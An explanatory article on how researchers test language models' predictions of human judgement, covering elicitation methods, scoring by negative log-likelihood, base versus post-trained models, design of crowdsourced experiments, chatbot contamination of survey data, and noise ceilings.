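# Using human behavioural experiments to test AI predictions of human judgement

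## What it means to test a prediction of human judgement

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Researchers use these models, as well as image-recognition models, to predict human judgement, such as how people will answer a survey question, rate a sentence, choose between two gambles or label a photograph. To test a prediction, they give people and the model the same items (questions or stimuli) and compare the responses. Behavioural fit is how closely the two sets of responses match, errors included. People's responses serve as the answer key, whereas in most tests of AI systems an expert writes the key.

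### The correct answer and the human answer

A colony of bats doubles every day and takes 60 days to fill a cave. How many days does it take to fill half the cave? The answer is 59, since one more doubling fills the rest, but many people answer 30. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 puzzles like this, each with a tempting wrong answer, and gave them to about 500 people and a series of OpenAI models. People solved 38% and gave the tempting answer to 55%. ChatGPT-4 solved 96% and never gave the tempting answer.

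ChatGPT-4 solved the puzzles very well, but its answers were poor predictions of what those 500 people would write because they missed nearly all of the people's mistakes. The older GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer, as people often did, but it did so too often (80%) and was correct too rarely (5%). A model with good behavioural fit would distribute its answers roughly as people did, with 38% correct, 55% tempting and 7% other mistakes.

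The same thing happens with general knowledge. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had models play hundreds of named people estimating obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With the most recent models, most of the simulated people gave exactly 660 degrees centigrade. Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

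Newer models have not closed the gap. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6, on a set of behavioural-science tasks. Three of them answered 95.6% of questions from an economics olympiad correctly. When the task was to predict a person's answer to a personality question from that person's demographics, the best of the 20 was right 32.4% of the time. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because people vary and no model could reach 100% on the second task. Still, a model's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at the other. Economists and psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between normative theories, which cover how people should choose, and descriptive theories, which cover how they do choose.

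### Three ways to get a prediction out of a model

Researchers can read the probability of each response directly from a language model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) did this for bargaining games in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They gave the model the rules and the dialogue up to the player's decision, then read the probability that each decision word would come next. If "accept" has a probability of 0.54 and "reject" has 0.36, with the other 0.10 spread over irrelevant words, they divide 0.54 by the total of 0.90 and get a 60% prediction of acceptance. This calculation is reliable only when the decision words hold most of the probability, so they excluded comparisons between two models if either gave those words less than 80%.

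Another way is to run the model many times and count its answers. In principle this gives the same result as reading the probabilities, because, as Aher and colleagues point out, the probabilities are the fractions one would get from infinitely many runs. In practice, researchers who count answers often change the answer format too. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used a method they call emulation, in which models answered survey questions in free text, as if in an interview, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's categories.

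Researchers can also ask the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this estimation, and other papers use the term "verbalized distribution". A variant is to ask the model for the answers of 30 imaginary people all at once.

These methods can give very different results. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that option probabilities are usually concentrated on a few answers, much more so than real opinion. Nicole Meister, a Stanford graduate student, and colleagues found that the probabilities resembled human answers less than either the answers of the 30 imaginary people or the verbalized distribution did, according to Stanford's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects*. *QSTN* (2025), which compared methods on several surveys, including American and German election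 surveys, also found significant differences and advises against using token probabilities at all.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that, on fixed-option survey questions, the probability of the answer's first token closely tracks the results of repeated sampling and requires far less computation. This supports using first-token probabilities in place of repeated sampling, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about sharpness, because two measurements of the same model can agree with each other and still be far from what people answered.

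For judgements about language, the ranking is reversed. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that a model's probabilities measured its linguistic knowledge better than asking it about sentences did. This is likely because a model's knowledge of which word can follow which is in its next-word probabilities, whereas the share of Americans with a given opinion is a fact about the world that the model may have learned from text and can report.

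The choice of method can even reverse the conclusion about a model. Huang and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, with both methods. It ranked second when they sampled its answers and last when they asked it for the distribution.

A model's "probability" of 60% can mean a 60% chance that one particular person says yes or that 60% of people say yes, and the number may be accurate for one but not the other. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They instructed it to predict the answer that a randomly drawn respondent had actually given, even if that answer was not the most correct or socially desirable. Jev was within 2 percentage points of the survey share on whether men and women are similar in workplace abilities,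 but off by 23.5 points on whether they are similar as parents. Even on the workplace question, it was far off for one subgroup. Among women who described themselves as having traditional values, 62.4% saw the sexes as similar at work, while Jev predicted 19.7%.

### Levels at which a prediction can pass or fail

As the workplace question shows, a model can be right about a population and wrong about a group within it, so the level of the test matters.

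The least strict test is whether a model predicts the direction of an experimental effect, such as whether a message about vaccines raises or lowers trust compared with no message. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers have validated models against people. In the largest study of direction it found, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model that finds an effect nearly everywhere will agree with most published findings. A stricter test compares the size of the predicted and measured effects. Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 476 experimental treatments. Stanford reports that the predictions had a correlation of 0.85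 with the measured effects, though Hullman and colleagues add that the predicted effects were too large.

The next finer test compares the predicted and actual mean response to each item. Shapira and colleagues used 1,001 choices between two lotteries, each faced by about 30 people, and correlated the model's probability for an option with the share of people who took it. The mean determines the whole distribution for a yes-or-no choice, but not for a five-point scale. If half the respondents answer 1 and half answer 5, a model that always answers 3 gets the mean right even though nobody answered 3. The distribution therefore needs its own test. *Beyond Averages* (2026) documents a failure of this kind in consumer surveys, where models reproduced how preferences shifted between conditions reasonably well but missed the spread in how many units people would buy, including the rare large purchases.

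Many experiments have each participant respond dozens or hundreds of times, so a test can examine single trials. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) looked at tasks in which the chooser learns from experience which option pays. The models' choices looked human when added up over the task but not when sorted by what had just happened, because the models relied heavily on the most recent outcomes in a way that people do not.

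The last level is the individual. If 60% of a sample answers yes, a model that predicts "60% yes" for every respondent gets the mean and the distribution exactly right but can't tell one respondent from another. A model can do well on populations and poorly on individuals, or the reverse. In the rankings of Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 came third of 20 at predicting individuals and ninth on distributions, while Centaur came 18th on individuals and second on distributions.

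### Scoring a single response

For trials and individuals, researchers need a score that works on one response at a time. The usual one is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to the option a person then picks. The cost is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, the nat being the unit that comes with natural logarithms. A coin flip gives 0.5 to each of two options and costs 0.69 whichever the person picks. Over N responses, with p_i the probability the model gave to the i-th response,

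NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

and lower is better.

NLL penalises misplaced certainty. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has almost no loss for the people who choose A but a loss of 4.6 nats for everyone else, so its average is 1.39 nats, twice the coin's loss. Both models have the same accuracy because both rate A as the likelier choice. A model that always gives a high probability to the correct answer to the bat puzzle has the same problem as the second model, but to a greater degree.

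Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, applied this score to Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. Each transcript contains the instructions, the stimuli and the person's responses in order, but only the responses count towards the score. When a response spans several tokens, they add up the tokens' log-probabilities before averaging over responses. In one transcript, the participant has to press one key for real words and another for invented ones, and wrongly presses the key for invented words when shown "seaplane". The more probability the model gave to that wrong key, the better it scores on that response.

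The best model they tested had an average NLL of 1.557 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.21 for the response a person made. This score is not comparable with the coin's 0.69, because the collection also includes tasks with many possible responses, such as free word association. NLL values are meaningful only when compared with other scores on the same data.

### Base and post-trained models

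A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A post-trained model, such as a chatbot, is a base model that developers have trained further, for instance to follow instructions or to reason towards correct answers. One might expect base models to match human judgements more closely, because they learn from what people wrote, including their mistakes, while post-training rewards good answers.

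Binz and colleagues found that post-training mostly makes models worse at predicting human responses. On average, instruction-tuned models fitted the responses worse than their own base models by 0.11 standard deviations, and reasoning models by 0.14. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of the Qwen family. Overconfidence, which NLL penalises, cannot fully explain the worse fit, because the post-trained models were also less accurate at predicting people's choices. The decline is not inevitable, since Centaur's extra training on human responses improved its fit on tasks it had not seen.

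Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The post-trained model was more often the better predictor in one-shot games, by about four to one, and in choices between lotteries, by about two to one. They attribute this to post-training pulling predictions towards normative solutions, which makes predictions more accurate where people stay close to those solutions and less accurate where people retaliate, reciprocate or hold a grudge.

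This is hard to reconcile with Binz and colleagues, who found that post-trained models did worse in every domain, including risky choice. Part of the conflict may come from the scoring measures. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which does not penalise overconfident predictions as long as they rise and fall with people's choices.

Whether a base or a post-trained model predicts better can also depend on how the prediction is obtained. On 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to change to turn the model's distribution into the human one. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, sampling answers gave an error of 0.27 with the base version and 0.43 with the post-trained version, whose answers were nearly all alike. Asking for the prediction outright gave errors of 0.22 and 0.19, respectively. Although the base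 version did better at sampling, it only matched the error from spreading answers evenly over all options. Base models did beat that baseline on a second measure, which takes the order of the options into account.

Researchers often have no choice, because developers do not release the base versions of the leading commercial models. Hu and Levy also warned in 2023 that closed interfaces keep researchers from seeing the model's probabilities.

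### Three claims of rising strength

The most modest claim is that a model predicts people's judgements on a stated kind of item and at a stated level. This alone is useful to behavioural scientists, who can simulate ten versions of an experiment, pick the most promising and run it with human participants. If the prediction was wrong, the human data will show it.

A stronger claim is that the model's answers can replace human data, in which case no experiment with people follows to catch the model's errors. Developers rely on this claim whenever they use a model to grade text that people would otherwise have graded. Grief-Albert and colleagues used their second model this way to sort interview replies, and its agreement with a human expert was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Behavioural scientists who want to skip the human sample also rely on the claim. Hullman and colleagues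 argue that a good match on some experiments cannot guarantee that the next will be free of systematic bias, unless researchers collect some human data and correct for the difference statistically.

The strongest is the shared-process claim, that a model and people reach their responses by the same kind of processing. It matters most to cognitive scientists, who want to learn from the model how people think. Good prediction alone does not establish it, because a table of last year's answers to the bat puzzle would predict this year's answers fairly well without any reasoning. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) traces much of the dispute to a disagreement in the philosophy of science. One side holds that a model whose workings nobody understands can still represent the mind if its results are reliable. The other also wants evidence about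 the internal processing, because a flawed procedure can produce the right output.

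## Designing the crowd-sourced experiment

Researchers usually collect the human responses through a crowdsourcing platform, a website where people take studies for pay. The two most common are Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The experiment's design limits what researchers can conclude from comparing these responses with the AI's predictions. The two may differ because only the participants or only the AI saw certain instructions, or agree because workers passed the questions to a chatbot.

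### Choosing and writing the items

A result applies to the items in the test and, if the researcher sampled them well, to the larger set they came from. Defining that set before sampling from it helps. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, took 200 excerpts from recorded community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and asked people which themes from a list each excerpt touched on. Hand-picked items support a narrower claim. The 150 puzzles of Hagendorff and colleagues all have a tempting wrong answer, so people's score of 38% shows how well they solve trick puzzles, not how well they reason in general.

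Researchers often write new items, since a model may have memorised published ones, and keep them offline until they have run the model. For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote short everyday scenes in 11 categories, many of them differing from another scene by a single word. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say what happens to the soup. People do well on this, but when the soup is on the table instead, they often fail to say that it gets colder. Because only one word has changed, the researchers know what caused the difference in the answers.

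### Showing people and the model the same thing

The simplest way to match conditions is to give the models the same text as the participants. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) gave its models the participants' instructions and 10-point rating scale. Researchers can also adapt the human task to match the model's. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, a model graded the assistants' answers and explained the problems it found, so the researchers had the human raters write explanations too.

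People and language models can be given the same text but face different tasks. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) showed people a sentence one word at a time, 400 milliseconds per word, then gave them five seconds to answer a question about it and counted late answers as wrong. A language model has no such time limit, and it can still access every word of the sentence when it answers. Some of the human errors in such a design come from how the sentence is displayed.

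Letting participants reread the text can change whether people or models score higher. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined an earlier study in which people answered questions about tricky statements with 90% accuracy, compared with 81% for GPT-4 and 76% for the open model Falcon-180B-Chat. Those participants may have been able to look back at the statement while reading the question, so the paper tested new participants who had to answer without rereading. Their accuracy was 73%, below both models.

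It is debatable whether the new condition is fairer. Answering without rereading is closer to how people follow speech, but a model that keeps the whole statement in its context is arguably more like a person with the page in front of them. The display seems to have changed human accuracy by 17 points, which is more than the original gap between people and either model.

The same paper found that the earlier study had put the models at a disadvantage by making them answer in a fixed yes-or-no format. Llama-2-70b's judgements looked more like people's when the researchers instead read the probabilities it assigned to the answers. Studdiford and Lupyan avoided this problem by having people choose between two completions and comparing the model's scores for the same two.

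Human participants also usually get a few practice trials with feedback, while the model gets only the instructions. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) gave models practice too. It used the n-back task, in which participants see a series of letters and say whether the current letter matches the one n places earlier. The models worked through short example sequences with feedback until they got two in a row right, up to ten attempts. With practice, Gemma 2 27B improved when it had to look two letters back but got worse at three, and Qwen 1.5 14B never passed the practice. Qwen's failure is informative because an experimenter would not go on to test a person who had failed the practice.

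### Running the session

People answer items one after another, so they get tired, learn, and compare each item with the last. Researchers shuffle the order for each person so that these effects don't fall on the same items every time. A model that gets every item in a fresh conversation isn't affected by earlier items. To make the two comparable, researchers can either give the model the person's whole sequence or give each person only one real item, as the sentence-processing study did after two practice items. Researchers also need to shuffle the answer options, since their order can change which one a model picks.

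Comprehension checks test whether people understood the task. Schroeder and colleagues made theirs from pilot excerpts on which at least 13 of 15 people had agreed about a theme, and hid two among each worker's 20 real items. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks. Attention checks only test whether people are reading. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, a psychology study, required participants to type a highlighted word with its odd capitalisation, and excluded the 69 of 509 who didn't.

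In a test of behavioural fit, a check must not remove the errors that the model is supposed to predict. Using the bat puzzle as a comprehension check would exclude everyone who answered 30, and the remaining sample would look more like ChatGPT-4. Strict rules also exclude ordinary people. Justin Sulik, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that a momentary lapse doesn't make the rest of a person's data poor.

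For this reason, researchers should fix the exclusion rules before they see any data, ideally in a preregistration, a dated plan filed before the study. Otherwise they could try several rules and keep the one that gives the best fit. They should fix the prompt in advance for the same reason. Jessica Hullman, lead author of the validation review described earlier, noted in a 2025 blog post that researchers often have to adjust an experiment's procedure before a model gives stable results, which gives them more freedom than they would have in a study with people alone. A reasonable remedy is to adjust the prompt on a separate set of items and then leave it unchanged.

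Payment affects how much care people take. The sentence-processing study paid £0.30 for under two minutes, or £10.58 an hour. Sulik blames some notoriously bad MTurk data on low pay for a long and boring task. A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to look the answers up, which is a problem when the aim is to record their ordinary mistakes.

Finally, some items should appear twice, far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with a second group of participants. If people change their own answers, a model can't be expected to predict them perfectly. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites a study that compared models with people's own consistency and found that the models reproduced people's survey answers about as accurately as the same people did two weeks later.

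### More items or more raters

Every response costs money, so a researcher has to choose between more items and more raters (people answering) per item. Suppose a fraction p of people would say yes to an item. With n raters, the standard error of the measured share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an evenly split item this is 0.10 with 25 raters and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many people.

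The table shows three ways to allocate 5,000 responses. The last column gives the standard error of the average gap, across all items, between the model's predicted share and the human share. These figures hold if the true gap varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.20 and every response comes from a different person.

| Items | Raters per item | Error for one evenly split item | Error for the average gap |
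|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.029 |
| 200 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.009 |

Using more items is better for measuring how well a model predicts a whole class of judgements. The noise in each item largely averages out across many items, and a small set may happen to suit the model. HumanAgencyBench takes roughly this approach, with 900 items and 5.2 ratings each, and the sentence-processing study had 538 items with 10 people each.

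More raters per item are better when the question is about particular items, such as whether changing one word changes the answer. The standard error of the difference between two evenly split items is 0.14 with 25 raters each and 0.07 with 100, so with 25 a real difference of 0.15 would be hard to tell from noise. More raters also help when the researcher wants the spread of answers on each item, or a single "human answer" by majority vote. If 60% of people would say yes, the majority of a five-person panel will say no 32% of the time, and the majority of a 25-person panel will say no 15% of the time.

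Questions about individuals need many responses from each person, which the calculation in the table does not account for. If 50 people answer 100 items each, the 5,000 responses come from only 50 people, and an unusual group will skew every item in the same direction.

### Chatbots among the participants

All of this assumes that the respondents are human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that takes a whole survey as an invented person and remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, this is probably because researchers designed such checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, and language models are good at following instructions.

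Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this shows less than Westwood's title suggests, because completing a survey when its author supplies the link is much easier than joining a platform, building up an account history and staying undetected over many studies. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

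Several groups have since measured how often AI agents answer online surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection tests on seven platforms, and on 211 people in person to see how often real humans fail them. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for fully automated respondents among 5,200 participants.

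Other researchers looked for participants who get help from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran a short survey on attitudes to drones and examined how participants typed and pasted their written answers. Asher, Gold and colleagues (*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, 2026) used keystroke records from 928 people. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026) had the most direct evidence, as they matched ChatGPT histories that 408 Prolific workers had agreed to share with records of 712,930 submissions by those workers across more than 127,000 studies.

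| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | People failing any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Automated respondents | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Xu and Malkin | People with AI-assisted written answers | under 10% | over 80% |
| Asher and colleagues | People with pasted or outsourced text | about 9% | not tested |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with ChatGPT help | 1% | not tested |

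The numbers differ partly because they measure different things. In the ChatGPT histories, 68% of workers had used AI help at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions. Workers also use more help on written questions than in an average study. Sehgal and colleagues may have undercounted because most of their workers also used other AI services, although choosing weekly ChatGPT users raises the estimate.

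The studies agree that the platform matters a great deal. Prolific funded the study by Gordon and colleagues. Westwood, who declined to take part, told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders can't check its detection tool. But Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, also found the lowest failure rate on Prolific, and it was statistically indistinguishable from the 2.4% among people tested in person. MTurk was the worst platform in every study that tested it. Amazon announced that it would close MTurk on 30 September 2026 (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*), but researchers still use data collected there.

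Workers also use AI on multiple-choice items. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in the ChatGPT histories involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's own detector covers only open-ended questions. Workers also risk little by using AI, since they were paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly forbidden it.

Researchers can partly guard against participants using AI in several ways. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it, but fewer than five of 50 had used it without the request, so the difference could be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, data quality fell. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, add that drawing attention to AI can make honest participants suspicious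 and change how they behave. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, rates text-heavy tasks as most at risk and supervised or identity-checked settings as less at risk. It is sensible to run part of the experiment in person and check whether the model's fit is the same there.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect free text from crowds. Of 100 researchers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, and six of those 44 had kept them in the data with no special treatment.

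### How AI-written answers inflate agreement

AI-written answers are a more serious problem here than in most studies, where they are a source of error like any other. The researcher is measuring how closely a model resembles people, and these answers mix model output into the human data used for the comparison.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect on the theme-labelling task. One group of workers saw no suggestions, while another saw GPT-4's labels first and could change them. They scored each group's agreement with GPT-4 using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The score was 0.47 for the unassisted workers and 0.79 for the assisted ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from the workers' labels moving towards them.

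Workers who secretly consult a chatbot would probably raise the score of the model under test, even if they used a different model. GPT-4's labels agreed with Llama's at 0.62, better than either model agreed with the unassisted workers, so an answer copied from one model tends to resemble another's.

A small share of copied answers has a modest effect. If 10% of the participants in the puzzle study had pasted in answers from ChatGPT-4, the apparent human accuracy would have risen from 38% to about 44%, and the gap between people and ChatGPT-4 would have shrunk by a tenth. In real cases, the participants whom Asher and colleagues flagged also outscored the others, by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Rilla and colleagues note that AI-written answers also vary less than people's, so they would make the human spread look narrower and hide this known fault in the models.

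The bias can also work against the model. The automated responses that Gordon and colleagues caught were mostly inconsistent and looked like the work of older, cruder bots, and random answers lower agreement with any model. Copied chatbot answers would also count against a base model that reproduces human mistakes well. In a comparison of base and post-trained models, they would tend to favour the post-trained one, because the chatbots workers use are also post-trained.

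### Who the crowd is

Even when every participant is human, the sample may not represent people in general. Sehgal and colleagues counted 101,954 active Prolific workers in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. Xu and Malkin recruited only in the United States, and their participants on both platforms were predominantly white. These workers also volunteer for studies repeatedly. *Public opinion trends in American society* warns that such professional respondents may differ from other people, and contrasts them with the new samples that the long-running General Social Survey draws for its interviews.

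The stated country can also be wrong. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, and colleagues showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk workers with a record of poor data. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 96% of these workers used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, and that Litman's team concluded they were probably in India. Careful workers in India still provide human judgements, but a researcher who believes the sample is American will misread their answers.

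How good a model looks can also depend on which humans serve as the standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) took texts from 14 published papers and compared the original human coders with crowd workers and language models. The models' agreement with the coders averaged 0.329 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the crowd workers' averaged 0.199. Because a model can agree with one group of people more than another group does, the finding that a model "agrees with humans" is incomplete until the researcher says which humans.

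A US sample supports a claim about Americans who take online studies. It probably overestimates how well a model predicts people elsewhere because, as Rilla and colleagues note, the text that models learn from over-represents Western norms. Testing a claim about people in general requires participants in other countries, working in their own languages, with a separate score for each group. The sample needed depends on the claim. The sentence-processing study rightly recruited only native English speakers because it was about how people read English, but that sample would be a poor basis for a claim about how people judge a moral dilemma.

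## The best score any model could reach

People disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, which limits how well any model can score. If 60% of people say yes to a question, a model that knows nothing about the individual respondents can be right for at most 60% of them, by always predicting "yes". The lowest average negative log-likelihood such a model can reach on that question is 0.67 nats, by giving "yes" a probability of 0.6.

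A dataset's noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach on it, given how much people's responses vary. A raw score means little without knowing that ceiling. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success at predicting whether a share price will rise or fall, but a very poor result at predicting the Earth's motion.

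### Splitting the raters in half

Suppose 40 people rate how natural some sentences sound, and a researcher correlates a model's ratings with the average human rating of each sentence. The averages are noisy, since another 40 people would have produced slightly different ones. To measure the noise, the researcher randomly splits the raters into two groups of 20, averages each group's ratings of each sentence, and correlates the two sets of averages. Suppose this correlation, called the split-half reliability, is 0.60.

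This figure is too low for the full dataset, because each half has only 20 raters. Let S be the variance, across sentences, of the averages that an unlimited number of raters would give, and N the variance of the noise in an average of 40 ratings. An average of 20 ratings has twice as much noise variance, so the two halves correlate at

r = S / (S + 2N)

The reliability of the full averages, meaning their expected correlation with the averages from another 40 people, is

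R = S / (S + N) = 2r / (1 + r)

The last expression is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.60 it gives 1.20/1.60, or 0.75.

The ceiling is higher than 0.75 because a perfect model would predict the noise-free averages, whereas another 40 people would add noise of their own. The perfect model's expected correlation with the measured averages is S / √(S × (S + N)), which simplifies to √R. Here that is √0.75, or 0.87. A model that correlates with the human averages at 0.70 therefore reaches 81% of the ceiling.

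Researchers who test how well models predict brain recordings often leave out the square root, according to *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026). The same mistake is possible with ratings, and it always makes the model look better than it is. The table shows how skipping one or both steps changes the result for the model at 0.70.

| Ceiling used | Value | Model's apparent share |
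|---|---|---|
| Split-half correlation, no correction | 0.60 | 117% |
| Square root only | 0.77 | 90% |
| Spearman-Brown only | 0.75 | 93% |
| Spearman-Brown, then square root | 0.87 | 81% |

The square root is the right ceiling only when the score is a correlation. If the researcher reports the share of variance explained, the model's score is 0.70 squared, or 0.49, and the ceiling is 0.75, so the model reaches 65% of the ceiling. The figures of 81% and 65% describe the same model on the same data, so researchers need to state which one they are reporting.

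A single random split can also give an estimate that is too high or too low by chance. Maier and colleagues recommend averaging over many splits, after the Spearman-Brown step but before taking the square root.

The ceiling depends on the number of raters. With 80 raters instead of 40, it would rise from 0.87 to 0.93, and the same model's expected correlation would rise from 0.70 to 0.75. Raw correlations from studies with different numbers of raters are therefore not comparable.

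The method also assumes that the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. Maier and colleagues show that noise shared by all the repetitions makes every estimate of the ceiling too high, because the shared noise looks like signal. In a crowdsourced study, this could happen if everyone saw the items in the same order and got tired at the same point, or if workers in both halves pasted in answers from the same chatbot.

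### A range for the ceiling

Some studies compare the model with each person separately instead of with the average. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did this with six image-recognition models in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They showed people six pairs of faces at a time and asked them to arrange the pairs by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Twelve people judged each of the 72 sets of faces, for a total of 864 participants. The score was the rank correlation between the model's order and one person's order, averaged over trials and people.

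The 12 people disagreed about the order, and each model gave a single order for all of them, so even an ideal model could not score perfectly. Guo and colleagues put upper and lower bounds on the ideal model's score.

The upper bound comes from averaging the ranks of all 12 people, turning the averages into a single order, and comparing that order with each person's. No other single order has a higher average correlation with the 12 people's orders, so no model that predicts the same order for everyone can score higher. The bound is generous because each person's answers are included in the average used to predict them.

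The lower bound is how well the other 11 people predict the person left out. A model that knew the population's true average should do at least this well, because 11 people give only a noisy estimate of that average.

The two bounds get closer as the group grows. Suppose half the variance in each person's answers is common to everyone and the other half is noise. With ordinary correlations, a perfect model would score 0.71. The bounds would be 0.68 and 0.74 with 12 people, but 0.58 and 0.82 with three, which is too wide a range for us to conclude much about a model that scores 0.60.

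On randomly chosen front-facing faces, none of the six models did significantly better than another. All six scored below the ceiling, so a better model was still possible. The gap to the ceiling grew when the researchers used faces chosen to make the models disagree.

Maier and colleagues warn against using the group average as an upper bound when the repetitions come from different people and the model makes a separate prediction for each person, so the warning doesn't undermine the face study. If one participant judges by hair and another by the shape of the jaw, a model that predicts each person's judgements separately can beat any single order. For such models, only lower bounds on the best possible score are available. Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range, from the raw score to the score divided by the lower bound, with a maximum of 1. A model that scores 0.50 against a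 lower bound of 0.68 would have a range of 0.50 to 0.74. They tested the estimators only on brain recordings and simulations of them, so the size of the errors in behavioural data is uncertain, although much of the algebra still applies.

### Comparing a model with a person's own retest

When a model predicts a particular person's answers, researchers can judge it against how consistently that person answers the same questions. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to answer as that person would. The participants and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

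The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, while the participants matched 81.25% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85, hence the claim that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar study of "digital twins", models prompted with a person's earlier answers, that reported 88% on behavioural economics experiments.

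Although the ratio is 85%, only 69% of the answers were right, and random guessing would score above zero. The 2024 paper estimated that random guessing would be right 27% of the time, by dividing 1 by the average number of options, 3.70. This is too low, because questions with few options raise the average chance of a correct guess by more than questions with many options lower it. When Park and colleagues later reran the study with Claude Opus 5.5, they simulated a random guesser and it scored 35%, which would be a normalised accuracy of about 0.43. If 35% counts as zero and the participants' retest as 100%, the interview-based simulations of 2024 reached roughly 73% and the demographic ones about half.

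A model can predict a person's answers better than their own retest does, so the retest is not a true ceiling either. If someone is undecided on a yes-or-no question and says yes 80% of the time, their two answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, giving it a normalised accuracy of 1.18. This happens because the retest compares two noisy answers, while the model's prediction need not be noisy. The split-half method uses a square root for the same reason. A score of 1.0 therefore means that a model predicts people as well as their earlier answers do, but a higher score may be possible.

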